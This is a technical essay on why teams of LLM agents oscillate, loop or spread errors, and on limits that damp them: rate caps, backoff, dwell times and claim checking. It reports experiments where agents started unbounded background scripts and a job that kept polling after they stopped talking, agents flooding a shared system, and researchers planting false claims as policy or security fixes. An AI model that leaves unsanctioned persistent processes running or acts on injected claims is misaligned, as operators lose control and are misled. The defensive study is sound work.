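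This analysis was exploratory. Itkin had planned to compare only runs in which the estimates moved noticeably, but two models had no such runs when correction was prompt. The instructions also produced much of the result, because they told agents to follow the suggestion and their peers and to use no outside knowledge. The agents passed a late correction on instead of damping it, but that doesn't establish that ordinary fact-checking works the same way.

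The larger study, in September 2026, was closer to ordinary fact-checking and had no clear result. Three agents answered 400 factual questions alongside four fixed peers that always gave wrong answers. Another instance of the same model acted as the verifier, using a short passage of evidence. Its feedback arrived either promptly or five rounds late. Itkin measured how much the share of wrong agents fluctuated over the last 24 of 48 recorded rounds.

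Agents often declined to answer, and an abstention is neither right nor wrong. Depending on how one treats the abstentions, delaying verification could have changed the average fluctuation by between −0.21 and +0.21 on one set of 200 questions, and by between −0.14 and +0.13 on the other. The results therefore don't show whether the delay made the answers more or less stable. On the second set, agents abstained slightly less often with the delay (11.6% against 12.8%), but the share of correct answers did not clearly change on either set.

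### What a linear model with a truthful verifier leaves out

In the model, the verifier always has the correct answer. When a real verifier is wrong, prompt, well-measured corrections would lead the agents to settle on its mistake.

A linear model also lets errors grow without limit, while the error in a written answer is bounded. Itkin notes that an unstable linear loop does not prove that a real system would keep oscillating. An answer that is simply right or wrong also can't overshoot the truth, as a numerical estimate can, but errors can oscillate without overshooting. For example, if faulty agents add 1 to an error in every round, a verifier might subtract the previous round's error, up to a maximum of 2. If the error can't go below zero, it runs through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and then repeats.

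In the model, agents influence each other equally, but workers usually have less influence on their orchestrator than it has on them. Every agent in the model also receives corrections of the same strength after the same fixed delay, whereas a language model may follow one correction and reject the next, or remember that it has already dealt with the point. Operators can't take a safe setting for "verifier strength" from the table, but they can use the general finding that corrections should be smaller when feedback is slower.

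### Critics, authors and message loops

An author agent and a critic agent can undo each other's work. If the critic alternates between asking for more detail and asking for a shorter text, the author may satisfy each request by restoring an earlier draft. According to *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), such pairs almost always stop after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the text is still improving. The cap saves money, but it doesn't show whether the text has settled or the agents would have changed it back in the next round.

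Shrivastava proposes stopping when consecutive drafts no longer change in meaning and their measured quality stops improving. If two agents alternate between two very different drafts, consecutive drafts keep changing, so this rule doesn't stop them. An operator therefore also needs to compare each draft with older ones, for example by their fingerprints.

*What are you talking about* summarises a study of designer and programmer agents in 12 combinations of seven open-source models. Letting the agents talk to each other did not reliably lead to correct or stable solutions.

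In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke loops in agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a model persistent memory, messaging and scheduled jobs. They got the idea from an incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their owner took one down. But a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, so they were not keeping the exchange going by themselves. An operator who suspects a loop should first check the log for outside messages.

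The researchers then made four attempts with two agents, Ash and Flux, both running the model Kimi K2.5:

1. Ash had to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed. It waited about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped.
2. Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file. It started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
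3. Ash and Flux had to compare notes on their projects. Flux took its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare the two. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.
4. Each agent had to answer every message from the other with its thoughts and a further question. They continued for about an hour, then stopped their scheduled relay jobs without being told to.

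In the fourth attempt, the instructions called for exactly one reply to every message. This set the loop gain to 1, so the exchange would neither grow nor fade until somebody stopped it. The agents also found new work and designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. Four attempts can't establish how often loops arise in normal use, but they show that agents may stop a conversation and still leave something running. Flux, for example, had set up a job that would check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

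A simpler loop occurred when the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered, so they eventually restricted it to unread emails.

### Programs that compete for resources

Researchers studied delayed feedback among software agents long before language models. Huberman and Hogg described "computational ecologies" in 1988, in which many programs choose between resources using imperfect and outdated information. According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), simulations by Kephart and colleagues in 1989 agreed with Huberman and Hogg's equation for these systems.

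Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, restate the model for two resources. If *f* is the fraction of agents using resource 1, it changes according to

d*f*/d*t* = −*α*[*f*(*t*) − *ρ*(*f*(*t* − *τ*))]

where *α* is the rate at which agents reconsider their choice, *τ* is the age of their information, and *ρ* is the probability that an agent prefers resource 1 on the basis of that information. When resource 1 looks better, agents move there. They keep arriving after it has become crowded, because the crowding does not yet show in their information. Then they leave together. With long delays, the swings can become chaotic, meaning that they never repeat and tiny differences at the start lead to completely different histories.

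Agents in the example can overreact strongly to small changes in use. The two resources have equal payoffs when 75% of agents use resource 1, but the moderate uncertainty assumed about payoffs shifts the resting point to about 70%. Near that point, one extra percentage point of agents on resource 1 lowers the share that would choose it by about 3.4 points. I calculate from the equation that oscillation begins once the information is older than about 0.6 times the average interval between an agent's decisions.

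Greater uncertainty makes the system more stable, because agents then respond less sharply to small differences. It also makes the system less efficient, because the agents move towards an equal split even when another split would serve them better. *Beliefs and Cooperation* finds that more uncertainty, or more diversity among the agents, can also stabilise a group deciding whether to cooperate, however long the delay.

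*Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1991) uses diversity to help agents settle. Agents choose among several strategies for using information, and more of them adopt the strategies that do better. In an example by Youssefmir and Huberman, 100 strategies use information between 5 and 45 time units old, and 99% of agents start with the strategy that uses the freshest. The system is chaotic at first, then settles as the agents spread out over the strategies. Giving every agent fresher information would be one cure, but it also helps if the agents do not all react at once.

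The system can still become unstable again. Many mixes of strategies keep it stable, so the mix drifts at random and occasionally reaches one that doesn't. In simulations with thousands of agents, this caused sudden bursts of activity, which the reward mechanism then damped. When agents switched strategies faster, the system recovered sooner but had more bursts. The figures don't apply to language models, because the simulated agents follow simple rules, but language models also risk herding. If an orchestrator runs 50 instances of one model and shows them all the same load report, many may well choose the same server.

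### Instability in larger systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about many agents that depend on a few models. Its main historical example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. The programs acted much faster than their human supervisors could react.

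Hammond and colleagues list several kinds of instability besides runaway feedback. Agents that learn from one another can cycle, even when their learning method reliably finds the best strategy for a single agent. In some models, chaotic behaviour can become the norm as the number of agents rises. A small change, such as adding one agent, can also push a system past a threshold where its overall behaviour changes abruptly. Operators therefore can't assume that a team will behave much the same after they add an agent.

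Most of the evidence comes from small, abstract games with simple learning programs, and in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. For safety-critical systems, they suggest pausing agents when their behaviour crosses set thresholds, much as trading was temporarily halted during the flash crash, and returning to earlier strategies. They also suggest controlling whether models update at the same time, so that the whole population doesn't change its behaviour at once.

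## Limiting how often and how many agents act

The orchestrator can limit how often agents act, how many act at once and how long they keep trying, even though it often can't shorten the delay that makes them overcorrect. An ordinary program can enforce these limits without interpreting the agents' reasoning.

| Limit | What it stops | How to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on simultaneous agents | overload of a service, test machine or reviewer | by the resource that runs out first |
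| Request quota | constant polling | capacity divided among the agents, with a margin |
| Growing, randomised waits | refused requests that all return together | double the wait after each refusal and randomise it |
| Dwell time | repeated corrections before the first takes effect | longer than the loop delay |
| Deadband | reactions to noise | above normal fluctuation, below the smallest useful correction |
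| Cap on retries or rounds | endless repetition | from the length of successful runs, counted for the whole job |
| Shared budget | costs that rise with the number of agents | by what the result is worth |
| Automatic cut-off | further load on something that keeps failing | at a failure rate well above normal |

### Sharing a service with limited capacity

*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which 11 coding agents started at once, sharing one account and network connection to their model. Three agents lost the connection and failed after using about 45,000 tokens each. The service could have handled all 11 one after another, and the researchers believe that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented the failures.

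A cap on simultaneous requests prevents this kind of overload. The operator can estimate a starting value by multiplying the permitted rate by the average duration of a request. If a service accepts 50 requests a minute and each takes 12 seconds, ten can run at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate cap for each scarce resource, such as model tokens, repository access or reviewers' attention. A single cap for the whole team either leaves some resources idle or overloads the scarcest one.

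A cap can also cause a deadlock. If ten coordinating agents fill all ten places and each waits for a subagent to finish, no subagent can start. Agents should therefore give up their places while they wait.

A request quota limits how often an agent may make requests, which matters when repeated requests have no downside for the agent. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they started background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent may have improved its own chances by asking more often, but the extra requests did not increase the system's capacity.

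A quota of one request every ten seconds would have cut each program's traffic by a factor of 300. The system should count requests per agent, not per program, because an agent can start several programs. Notifying agents when a place becomes free removes most of the need to poll. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on a protocol, but says this depends on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate. The system can enforce a quota even if the agents don't agree to it.

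*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, gives a simple rule. If the service has accepted *N* requests from an agent in the last *W* seconds, it accepts another only if

*N* < *L*

where *L* is the quota. Otherwise, it returns an error, if possible with the time the agent should wait. An agent that retries a change should send the same identifier again, so that a delayed retry doesn't make the change twice.

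### Retrying without a stampede

Agents that receive the same error at the same moment tend to retry at the same time. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 requests that switch to a backup service when the main one fails. The backup accepts 15 requests a minute, so it needs almost seven minutes to serve them all. If each refused request is retried after exactly two seconds, the backup receives up to 3,000 attempts a minute, and its limit never resets.

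The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, in which the wait grows after each failure and includes a random part. In the version by Agyemang and colleagues, the wait before retry *k* is

*d*ₖ = min(*d*_max, *d*_base · 2^*k* + *U*)

where *U* is a random number between 0 and *d*_base. With a base of one second and retries numbered from 0, the first wait is between 1 and 2 seconds and the fifth between 16 and 17. The random part does not grow with the wait, so requests that failed together still return within a few seconds of one another. Drawing the fifth wait at random from 0 to 16 seconds would spread them much further apart.

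Capping retries per request doesn't prevent a stampede either, because with three retries each, 100 failed requests can become 400. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a retry budget, which limits retries to a fixed share of all traffic. If the budget allows ten retries for every 100 requests, retries can add only 10% to total traffic, however many agents fail at once.

Agyemang and colleagues combine these limits in a proxy, a program that all the agents' requests pass through. The proxy retries failed requests and adjusts its own cap on simultaneous requests. The cap rises by half a request after each interval of fast replies and halves when replies are slow or an error occurs. One error therefore cuts a cap of ten to five, and the cap needs ten intervals of fast replies to recover.

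The proxy also contains a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off. When at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, it refuses all requests for ten seconds, then lets one through as a test. Normal service resumes if the test succeeds; otherwise the cut-off continues. A separate breaker for each service would keep one broken tool from stopping unrelated work.

In a simulation of the incident with 11 agents, 73% failed without the proxy. Capping simultaneous requests did not help by itself, as 82% still failed. With every proxy function except retries, 64% failed. With retries added, none failed in this test and 18% failed in another. These percentages come from very few agents. The simulated agents also failed at the first error that reached them, so the results exaggerate how much the proxy's retries would help real agents that already retry by themselves. Agyemang and colleagues argue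 that agents retrying separately would cause a surge of simultaneous requests, but they did not test this. When they ran ten agents on each of two local model servers, all the agents finished with or without the proxy.

### Why a cap on each agent can miss a loop

Suppose an author agent can take up to 20 turns per assignment, and a critic agent can send the draft back. Each return counts as a new assignment, so the author's turn count resets to zero. After 50 returns, the author may have taken 1,000 turns without exceeding its cap.

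*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches source code for loops with no firm limit. The program traces the paths by which one step can trigger more calls to models, tools or other agents, and checks whether a limit covers the whole path. The researchers confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of the 6,549 public projects they examined. The most common causes were unlimited retries (17), tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). In 26 cases, the loop ended only if the model's output happened to end it. For example, an assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty answer by asking the model for "a real output", and it can do so forever.

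The researchers confirmed these faults by reading the code, so they are potential infinite loops, not recorded incidents. Only 0.7% of the sampled projects are affected, but the program checks only for missing limits that are visible in the code, not for agents that make no progress within a very high limit.

The orchestrator can attach one step counter to the original request. If a request comes with 100 steps, the author agent, the critic agent and any subagents they start all draw on the same 100. A token budget can work the same way. The proxy by Agyemang and colleagues warns an agent at 85% of its budget, then saves its state and stops it at 100%. If agents can create more agents, the new ones need a share of the existing budget, because the total would have no limit if each new agent got its own.

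A shared budget also needs a rule for dividing it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested simulated users who each had their own agent, in settings that included a shared compute budget. The groups did worse than when one agent served everyone. In the budget setting, having a team leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results.

Some loops run too slowly to trigger a rate limit. Shapira and colleagues report that the exchange they set up between Ash and Flux lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, although they describe it as ending after about an hour in their account of the individual attempts. Over nine days, that averages fewer than 300 tokens an hour. An expiry date on every standing job would stop such a loop.

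*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several independent stopping rules for each loop. They include a cap of typically 20 to 50 steps, a limit on tokens, time or money, and a check for lack of progress, such as three identical outputs in a row. When progress stops, the loop should escalate the problem instead of trying again. A cap of 50 may be too low for long coding tasks, so the operator should check how many steps successful runs take and set the cap high enough for nearly all of them to finish.

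### Dwell times and deadbands

A dwell time is a period after any agent changes an item, such as the number of servers, during which no agent may change that item again. Suppose an agent acts every 10 seconds, but an action's effect takes 25 seconds to show in its reports. Without a dwell time, the agent acts at 0, 10 and 20 seconds before it can see what the first action did.

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, give a formula for the resulting overshoot. With step size *δ*, loop delay *τ* and time *T* between actions, it is at least

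*δ* · ⌈*τ*/*T*⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Steps of 2 therefore overshoot by at least 2 × 3 = 6. The formula counts all three steps as excess. If the first was still needed to reach the target, the value ends up only 4 beyond it.

To prevent this, the dwell time must exceed 25 seconds. The agent can then act at 0, 30, 60 and 90 seconds, and it sees the effect of each step before taking the next. But removing eight surplus servers in steps of two takes 90 seconds instead of 30. A language model's thinking time also adds to the loop delay. If an agent thinks for 40 seconds after reading a report, and its action takes another 20 seconds to show, the dwell time must exceed 60 seconds.

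A deadband keeps agents from reacting to noise by ignoring small changes. For example, if the number of servers a service needs varies by one from minute to minute, an arbiter can ignore changes of less than two, but the service may then run with one server too many or too few indefinitely.

### AURA: two controllers on a mobile network

Natanzi and Tang built both limits into AURA, an arbiter for mobile networks. They tested it on a 5G system with simulated radio, which divides its capacity into 51 resource blocks. One service needs low delay and the other needs a high data rate. Each has a quota of blocks, and an energy-saving cap limits the total. Two controllers acted every five seconds without knowing about each other:

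- The delay controller added two blocks to the first service's quota when its delay exceeded 18 milliseconds. It also added two to the second service's quota when its data rate fell below 8 megabits per second.
- The energy controller lowered the cap by two blocks when less than 72% of the permitted capacity was in use, and raised it by two when use exceeded 92%.

Each rule makes sense alone, but the two conflict when they run together. The delay controller creates spare capacity to keep delay low, and the energy controller removes it as waste. Delay then rises, and the delay controller requests more capacity.

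Natanzi and Tang express this with two response functions. *B*₁(*C*) is the smallest quota that keeps delay within its limit when the cap is *C*, and *B*₂(*q*) is the largest cap that keeps enough of the capacity in use when the protected quota is *q*. The loop gain is the product of their slopes:

*g* = |*B*₁′ · *B*₂′|

If lowering the cap by one block makes the delay controller request 1.5 more blocks of quota, and each extra block of quota makes the energy controller lower the cap by 0.8 blocks, then *g* = 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A disturbance therefore grows by 20% on each trip round the loop. Natanzi and Tang argue that the system oscillates if *g* is above 1 and the loop delay is at least as long as the time between actions.

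#### Three checks and a priority order

With AURA, the controllers send proposals instead of changing the network directly. The arbiter admits a proposal only if it passes three checks:

1. Feasibility: the quotas still fit within the cap, the cap does not exceed the network's capacity, and the protected service keeps its minimum quota.
2. Dwell time: nobody has changed the same value in the last 8 seconds. The researchers estimated the loop delay at about 7 seconds.
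3. Deadband: the change is at least one block.

If proposals conflict, the arbiter prioritizes restoring the protected service, then the other service's data rate, then energy saving. If a proposal fails a check, the arbiter reports which one to the controller that made it.

The argument that this system settles has three steps. First, because the dwell time exceeds the loop delay, each change to a value takes account of the previous one. Second, each admitted change improves the most important unmet goal without harming any more important goal. Third, there are only finitely many combinations of quotas and cap, so the improvements must end. The final combination satisfies the feasibility rules but may not be the best available.

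Natanzi and Tang only sketch their proofs, and this one has gaps. The dwell time applies to each value separately, so the energy controller can still react to a measurement taken before the latest quota change. The second step also relies on the feasibility check to block harmful changes, but that check tests only quotas and the cap, not the delay users experience.

#### Results

Each arrangement ran five times for six minutes, with two periods of higher load. The table shows the averages. The swing figures exclude the first 40 seconds. The last two rows give the share of measurement periods in which a service missed its target.

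| | No controllers | Delay controller alone | Both, no arbiter | Both, with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in the cap (blocks) | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Swing in the protected quota (blocks) | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Protected service too slow | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Other service starved | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

AURA reduced the swings in the cap from 8.4 blocks to 0.4, and starvation of the other service from 40–55% to 0.3%. Starvation was worst when the delay controller ran alone, so the interaction did not cause it. The swings in the cap are better evidence of interaction, although no run tested the energy controller alone.

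The evidence for a lasting oscillation is weaker. The formula predicts swings of at least four blocks when each step is two blocks, actions occur every five seconds and the delay is seven seconds. During the second period of higher load, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, so only one run reached the predicted four blocks.

The protected service did not benefit. Its delay often exceeded the limit even without controllers because the simulated radio was noisy, and it missed the target most often with AURA. When the network ran at AURA's final settings without controllers, the miss rate was 87.0%, so the settings explain part of the increase. Natanzi and Tang suspect that frequent updates caused the rest.

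The experiment also provides little evidence about dwell times. Of 548 rejected proposals, 537 failed the feasibility check and 11 failed the dwell check. None failed the deadband check, because every step was larger than the deadband. At AURA's final settings, the quotas of 26 and 18 blocks added up to the cap of 44. The delay controller therefore could not raise a quota and the energy controller could not lower the cap, so the two blocked each other. Natanzi and Tang propose letting a controller raise a quota and the cap in one action.

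Leaving the network alone worked about as well for the second service and better for the protected one, though with a cap of 48 blocks instead of about 44. Both controllers followed simple fixed rules and did not use language models. Natanzi and Tang expect AURA to work with any kind of agent because it checks only proposed changes, but they have not tested that.

### Why identical agents collide

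In Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, harness and context. When all three are the same, agents tend to make the same choice even when there are countless alternatives. When another group was asked to build something impressive, more than half of the agents made either ray tracers, which simulate light, or compilers that can compile themselves. In Anthropic's C compiler project, agents usually picked the "next most obvious" problem, which is likely to be the same one for all of them.

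*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two robots standing midway between two charging bays. If they are identical and decide at the same moment, any fixed strategy sends both to the same bay. Choosing at random would separate them half the time. Predicting the other robot doesn't help, because the prediction comes from the same reasoning. In the experiments in *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents that tried to predict an identical partner reproduced their own uncertainty about which target to choose.

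Identical reasoning helps when agents need to choose the same action. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of 13 models in games without communication, with each copy told that the others ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1, the worst possible, to 1, the best, with 0 marking a standard result for uncoordinated players. Many models scored above 0 when both players gained by choosing the same action, but several open-weight models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different ones. The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in most of the games. The researchers didn't test those two in larger groups, where most open-weight models did worse than the standard result once each agent had three options.

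Similar agents can also overload a shared resource. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had four agents decide in each round whether to request one of two available units. If each agent had tossed a coin, demand would have exceeded supply in 31.25% of rounds. Demand actually exceeded supply in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. Mori and Johnson attribute this to synchronised reasoning and recommend randomising the final action, but the agents may just have asked too often. In a related test, three agents with optimistic instructions competed for one unit, and each asked in about 90% of rounds. Independent decisions at that rate would overload the system in 97% of rounds, and the measured rate was 89%. A quota would limit excessive requests more directly than randomisation. The models were older, and the comparison between small and large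 ones is unreliable because the runs also differed in their instructions and other settings.

Staggered starts let later agents see what earlier ones have chosen, but only if the gap between starts is longer than the time an agent needs to choose a task and make its claim visible. If that takes 40 seconds and agents start five seconds apart, eight start before the first claim appears. A five-second gap might therefore prevent connection failures but not duplicated tasks.

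Staggered jobs also lose their spacing when agents repeat them at regular intervals. *Anonymous sharing is pairwise phase-blind* (2026) calculates that, for eight identical jobs whose timing varies by 1%, the staggered schedule has a 78% chance of lasting ten cycles but only a 1% chance of lasting 50. The timing of language-model agents varies much more, so the orchestrator would have to keep assigning new start times.

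The orchestrator can also make the agents differ from the start, for example by having a program assign each one a different task. If 30 agents instead pick at random from 100 tasks, they cover about 26 of them on average. Random choice therefore duplicates some work, but much less than if most agents took the most obvious task.

### What limits cost in an emergency

Limits slow down urgent actions as well as unnecessary ones. If agents may add only two servers every 30 seconds and a sudden rush of users requires 20 more, adding them takes ten steps, and the last comes four and a half minutes after the first. In the AURA test, the protected service was too slow in 92.2% of measurement periods during higher load with the arbiter, compared with 85.6% without it. The dwell time probably contributed little to this difference, since it blocked so few proposals.

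Allowing larger steps can help agents respond faster. Larger steps are safer when the dwell time is longer than the loop delay, because the agent sees the result of one correction before making another. The limits can also differ by direction. If too few servers would cause an outage and too many would only waste money, agents could add servers immediately but wait ten minutes before removing any.

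The orchestrator can also exempt emergencies from the normal limits. It should identify them from a measurement, such as the share of user requests that fail, because an agent whose proposal has been rejected has a reason to call it urgent. The exemption needs its own quota, such as three uses an hour. Once agents reach that quota, the orchestrator can alert a person and reserve a little capacity for whatever that person decides to do.

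## Changing who informs and directs whom

Rate limits and dwell times slow down every agent, including those that cause no trouble. The orchestrator can instead change the team's arrangement, meaning which agents read one another's messages and which assign work to others. The arrangement largely determines how far a mistake travels. Suppose one agent wrongly reports that the customer data has moved to a new server:

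| Arrangement | Who informs and directs whom | Where the false report goes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | each works alone, and a program collects the results | into one agent's result, where no other agent can correct it |
| Chain | each agent hands its work to the next | to every later agent, but never back to an earlier one |
| Hub | one coordinator assigns all the work and collects it | from a worker to the coordinator, who may repeat it; from the coordinator to everyone |
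| Hierarchy | planners assign work to other planners or to workers | from a planner to everyone below it |
| Open discussion | every agent reads every message | to everyone at once, although anyone can object |

Ten agents in an open discussion have 90 one-way links, since each reads the other nine, while a hub with nine workers has 18. But information doesn't have to follow the lines of authority. A coordinator can assign every task while the workers exchange results through a shared database. A false entry in that database can then spread as widely as in an open discussion.

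### A model of how a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. In each round, every agent that holds the claim has one chance to pass it to each agent that reads its messages. The probability that agent *i* holds the claim changes as follows:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + [1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)] · [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *βs*ⱼ(*t*))]

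- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*.
- *β* is the chance that one message from an agent that holds the claim convinces a reader.
- *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a round.
- The product covers all agents *j* whose messages agent *i* reads, and gives the chance that none of them convinces it.

If *β* = 0.4, one neighbour that holds the claim has a 40% chance of convincing an agent that does not yet hold it. Two such neighbours raise the chance to 1 − 0.6² = 64%, and three to 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. If the three keep repeating the claim and *δ* = 0.1, the probability that the agent holds it one round later is 0.9 × 0.784 + 0.216 × 0.784, or 87%.

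Three repetitions are no better evidence than one if all three neighbours got the claim from the same source. The formula describes what agents adopt, whether or not they have good reason to. It also treats the three attempts as independent, but an agent that has seen the correct server address will probably reject all three messages, so repetition may matter less than the formula predicts.

While few agents hold the claim, its spread multiplies by about 1 − *δ* + *βρ* per round. Here *ρ* is the network's spectral radius, which measures how strongly the links feed a claim back into the group. For five agents, *ρ* is 4 in an open discussion and 2 in a hub with messages in both directions. With *β* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.3, the claim's spread would grow by 10% per round in the discussion and shrink by 10% per round in the hub.

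Xie and colleagues therefore propose *βρ* > *δ* as an early warning. The rule gives no warning for a one-way chain, where *ρ* is 0 because no message returns to its sender. Yet in their test of a five-agent chain, the claim reached 92% of the agents.

The model fitted the measured curves closely, but this was an easy test. The "claim" was a meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as infected if it copied it. The fit also used two adjustable parameters for only four points on each curve. The fitted *β* was 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the open discussion. Agents in the discussion were less likely to copy any one message, but if four speakers repeat the codeword, the chance that an agent copies it is still 84%.

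### Planted errors in six frameworks

In a more realistic test, the researchers planted an outdated notice about a moved data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice; in the sixth, LangChain set up as a chain, 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the error. The error spread one agent at a time in chains, reached all workers once a hub's coordinator adopted it, and spread almost immediately in open discussions.

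Developers train models to follow standing instructions, so this was a severe test. When the researchers put false claims into ordinary messages instead, plainly worded claims hardly ever reached the final product, with one exception at 47% of runs. Presenting the claims as company policy or an urgent security fix raised the rate to 77–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both used a hub, so the arrangement alone cannot explain the difference.

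In both hubs, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, but the same error planted in a worker reached 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time, but their measure does not show how difficult a correction was. They counted the rounds of false content that had built up before the correction, and that number has to rise with delay. It went from 1.0 for a correction at step 2 to 3.9 at step 6.

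### Checking claims on the way

Their remedy leaves the links as they are and puts a checking program between the agents:

1. A small model splits each message into single claims.
2. The program compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from them and returns contradictory ones to the sender, with the evidence.
3. Some claims neither follow from the confirmed ones nor contradict them. In Speed mode, the program labels these as unverified and passes them on. In Balanced mode, it investigates those from influential agents, such as a coordinator. In Strict mode, it investigates them all.
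4. After a set number of failed rewrites, it removes the contradictory claims and releases the rest of the message, so a dispute can't block the team forever.

The table compares the three modes with having each agent review its own messages. It averages three types of planted message and three frameworks.

| Protection | Runs with a usable result free of the error | Tokens per such result | Time per such result |
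|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Speed | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

Strict mode gained five percentage points over Speed but used 2.7 times as many tokens. The ability to block messages was essential. A version that checked claims but could not block them kept the error out of only 3% of runs, about the same as with no protection (2%), and used almost 35,000 tokens.

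The checker could consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the experiment, but many operators have nothing comparable. Results also varied between frameworks. In LangGraph, even Strict mode left 23% of runs infected when the false claim was presented as a security fix.

### When a team does better than one agent

An arrangement that contains errors well may still perform worse than a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with independent agents, a hub, an open discussion, and a hybrid in which a hub's workers could also message one another. They tested up to nine models on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations, with the same tools and prompts. Teams typically had three workers, plus a coordinator in the hub. Each team shared the token budget that a single agent had to itself, which averaged about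 4,800 tokens per trial.

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent's score | Change with independent agents | Change with a hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts across websites | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| WorkBench | office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
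| PlanCraft | making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Open discussion scored 9% above a single agent on web search and 6% above on office tasks, slightly better than a hub on both. Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, teams scored 0.3% below a single agent.

The reasons for the two extremes appear in the logs. In one finance task, three workers separately examined news, company filings and effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to explore these one after another and covered less. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting. The coordinator split the same task into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting. Only crafting needed an agent, and messages about the other two jobs used up the budget.

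#### How much each arrangement amplified errors

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for open discussion, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a hub. The factor estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the logs, so 17.2 does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes.

The paper reports that teams failed 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. On average, a single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, independent agents on 37.0%, teams with a hub on 46.3% and teams in open discussion on 47.7%. These averages imply that independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, while teams with a hub or an open discussion failed at almost the same rate as a single agent.

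A hub did catch some kinds of error. Its agents left out relevant context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16–25% for single agents. But it needed 27.7 turns per task instead of 7.2, which may be why fewer omissions didn't raise overall success.

#### The 45% rule

The paper suggests using a single agent if it already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because little room for improvement remains. This warning is useful, but the threshold is rough. On WorkBench, an open discussion beat a single agent that scored 63%, and on Terminal-Bench, a hub did worse than a single agent that scored 34%.

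The statistical support is also weaker than the paper claims. The result that remains significant under the paper's strictest check is that teams score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher. The separate term for a shrinking benefit from extra agents is not significant under that check (*p* = 0.105).

With a shared budget, the comparison shows only whether a team is a better use of the same tokens. Many operators add agents because they are willing to use more tokens to finish sooner or take on a larger job, and 4,800 tokens is very little for that kind of work.

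### What newer models change

Kim and colleagues repeated the web search test with three models that they had not used to develop their predictions:

| Model | Single agent | Independent agents | Hub | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% |

A hub or open discussion was again the best arrangement, but independent agents no longer always did worse than a single agent. The test has only 100 questions, so a gap of three or four points could easily be chance. The hybrid did not win with any of the three models, although the paper's formula had predicted it would win with all of them.

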